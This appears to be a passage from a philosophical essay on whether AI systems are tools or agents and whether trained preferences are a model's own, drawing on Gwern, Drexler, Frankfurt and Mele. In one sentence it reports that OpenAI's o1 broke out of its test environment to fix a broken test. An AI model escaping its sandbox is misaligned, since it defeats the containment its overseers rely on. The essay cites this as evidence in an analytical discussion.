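Since the calculation is the same, a tool in this sense can be as intelligent as an agent. Karnofsky calls Google Maps a tool and also "far more intelligent than I am" at planning routes. So C2 can be true of a system even if C1 is false.

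He also considers a tool that improves itself. It could do so for a fixed number of rounds and then stop, and it would still only display its results. Its gains would come from itself, so it would meet even P1's requirement for intelligence and still be a tool in Karnofsky's sense.

The essayist Gwern Branwen replied that such tools would not remain tools for long. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes pressures on the people who build and buy AI to turn tools into agents. One pressure is speed. If each financial trade still has to wait for a person, a faster program can speed up trading only so much, a limit known as Amdahl's law. Another pressure is that people can start to make the results worse. In chess contests where each team combined humans and computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used programs to catch blunders. By about 2007, teams were increasingly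 losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that acting helps a system learn. For example, a robot arm learning to pick up a cup from a record of random movements would probably have no successful grips to imitate. An arm that instead tries its best guess, sees how close it came and tries again can gradually learn. Gwern therefore expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, as well as more useful.

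*Tools want to become agents* gives a shorter argument. Suppose a tool's owner asks it for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. If so, the owner can refuse only by accepting a plan that scores lower on the measure the owner chose.

Gwern's prediction about the market looks right so far. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that developers now deliberately build agents because their customers want them. It also mentions that OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test, which shows that a system can do much more than display advice. But o1 was still trying to complete a task that people had given it, so the incident is weaker evidence that it had goals of its own.

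The boundary between tool and agent can also be hard to draw. Gwern suggests that Google Maps may be a "secret agent". Google presumably tests different versions on its users to see which they use more. Drivers follow the routes, which changes the traffic, and their phones report the new conditions to Google. The program on the phone only gives advice, but the whole service affects traffic and adjusts to the results. Whichever of these we call the system, the number of people Google used to train its route planner doesn't determine whether it is a tool or an agent.

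### Progress without a self-improving agent

Being only tools might not prevent AI systems from greatly accelerating their own development, though people sometimes infer that it would. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gives a reason to think they could. It describes many separate AI services that each perform tasks, including the tasks of AI research, whereas Good had imagined a machine that designs a better machine.

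For example, one service might propose designs for a network, a second might write the training code, and a third might test the result. The finished network could then provide a better coding service, which would speed up work on the next network. No single service has to redesign itself or have improvement as its goal. In Drexler's account, agents are one product such services can provide, but progress does not depend on them.

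Drexler also distinguishes taking part in research from guiding and monitoring it. People can guide and monitor a process without doing each step, so human oversight need not make progress slow. The self-amplification in Burtsev's model, in which gains grow from one AI system to the next, could therefore happen in a laboratory where people set every goal and every AI system is a tool.

Anthropic in 2026 resembles this picture more than Good's. Claude writes most of the code, an automated reviewer checks it, and people choose what to build. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his general model had fitted the facts quite well, although language models were far from anything he had anticipated. But a single general model can now do many of the jobs he had expected specialised systems to do.

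Gwern and Drexler disagree about how useful agents will be compared with more specialised services, but both could be partly right. A laboratory might use thousands of agents even if none of them improves itself. So rapid progress is not evidence that a system has stopped being a tool, and we have no good reason to expect slow progress just because a system is called one.

### Goals that come from other people

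The software agent that moves a company's accounts is pursuing the company's goal. If the company cancels the job, the agent stops, whereas an employee would still want other things, such as lunch and perhaps a promotion. This is a good reason to doubt that the agent has goals of its own, but it would apply equally if the agent had learned accountancy without human help.

Training can also give a model preferences that persist across tasks. A chatbot that refuses to write a threatening letter, for example, has not adopted its user's goal. Because its developers trained it to refuse, the preference may seem to be theirs. This is close to the question of whether an artefact's states can have more than derived meaning, but philosophers separately debate when a person's desires are really the person's own.

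Harry Frankfurt's answer, first set out in a 1971 essay, depends on how a person's desires fit together now. Of two people addicted to the same drug, one might hate the craving and wish it did not control him, while the other is glad to have it and would try to revive it if it faded. In Frankfurt's view, the craving belongs to the willing addict in a way that it does not belong to the unwilling one, even if both became addicted in the same way. He contrasts both with a "wanton", a being that has desires but doesn't care which of them it acts on. He counted animals and very young children as wantons.

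Frankfurt accepted that on this view it doesn't matter where the desires came from. If a manipulator gave someone a whole new character and the person fully identified with it, the person would be responsible for acting on it. After all, circumstances beyond our control shape everyone's character.

Alfred Mele disagrees. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995) he describes two equally talented philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard because she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else, while Beth cares more about other things. Their dean wants more publications, so he hires psychologists to implant Ann's values in Beth without Beth's knowledge. Beth now works as hard as Ann and, when she thinks about it, approves of her new way of life. By Frankfurt's standard the two women's values are equally their own. Mele thinks only Ann's values are her own, because the psychologists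 bypassed Beth's ability to assess and control her values and left her unable to give up the new ones.

Suppose developers train a chatbot to admit ignorance instead of guessing. Frankfurt would have us ask whether the finished system cares which preference prevails when pleasing a user conflicts with being honest. If it does, and sides with honesty, that preference is its own even though people trained it. If it has preferences but doesn't care which of them it acts on, it is like what Frankfurt calls a wanton. The chatbot's statement that it values honesty is not enough evidence, because training may have produced the statement without the preference. Better evidence would be whether it stays honest in unfamiliar situations where a lie would please the user more.

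On Mele's account, it also matters what the system was like before training. A network that starts with random weights has no ability to assess values, so its first training can't bypass that ability. Similarly, parents teach a small child to share before the child can think about whether sharing is good. Mele's condition rules out a certain kind of past, so it doesn't automatically exclude a system whose first values came from someone else. Retraining is more of a problem. If a model could already weigh reasons for and against its preferences, and its developers then adjusted its weights to reverse those preferences, its position might be like Beth's. Nobody has established that present models can assess their values as Beth can, so this conclusion may not apply to them.

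Frankfurt and Mele write about autonomy and responsibility, which require more than having a goal. A sheepdog may be a wanton, but it still wants to chase sheep. The love of philosophy that psychologists gave Beth may not be fully her own, but unlike a calculator, she still has goals. So even if developers' methods prevent a model from being autonomous, the model may still have goals.

Mele's objection also does not depend on other people having changed Beth. A brain tumour that gave her the same values overnight would have bypassed her judgement just as completely.
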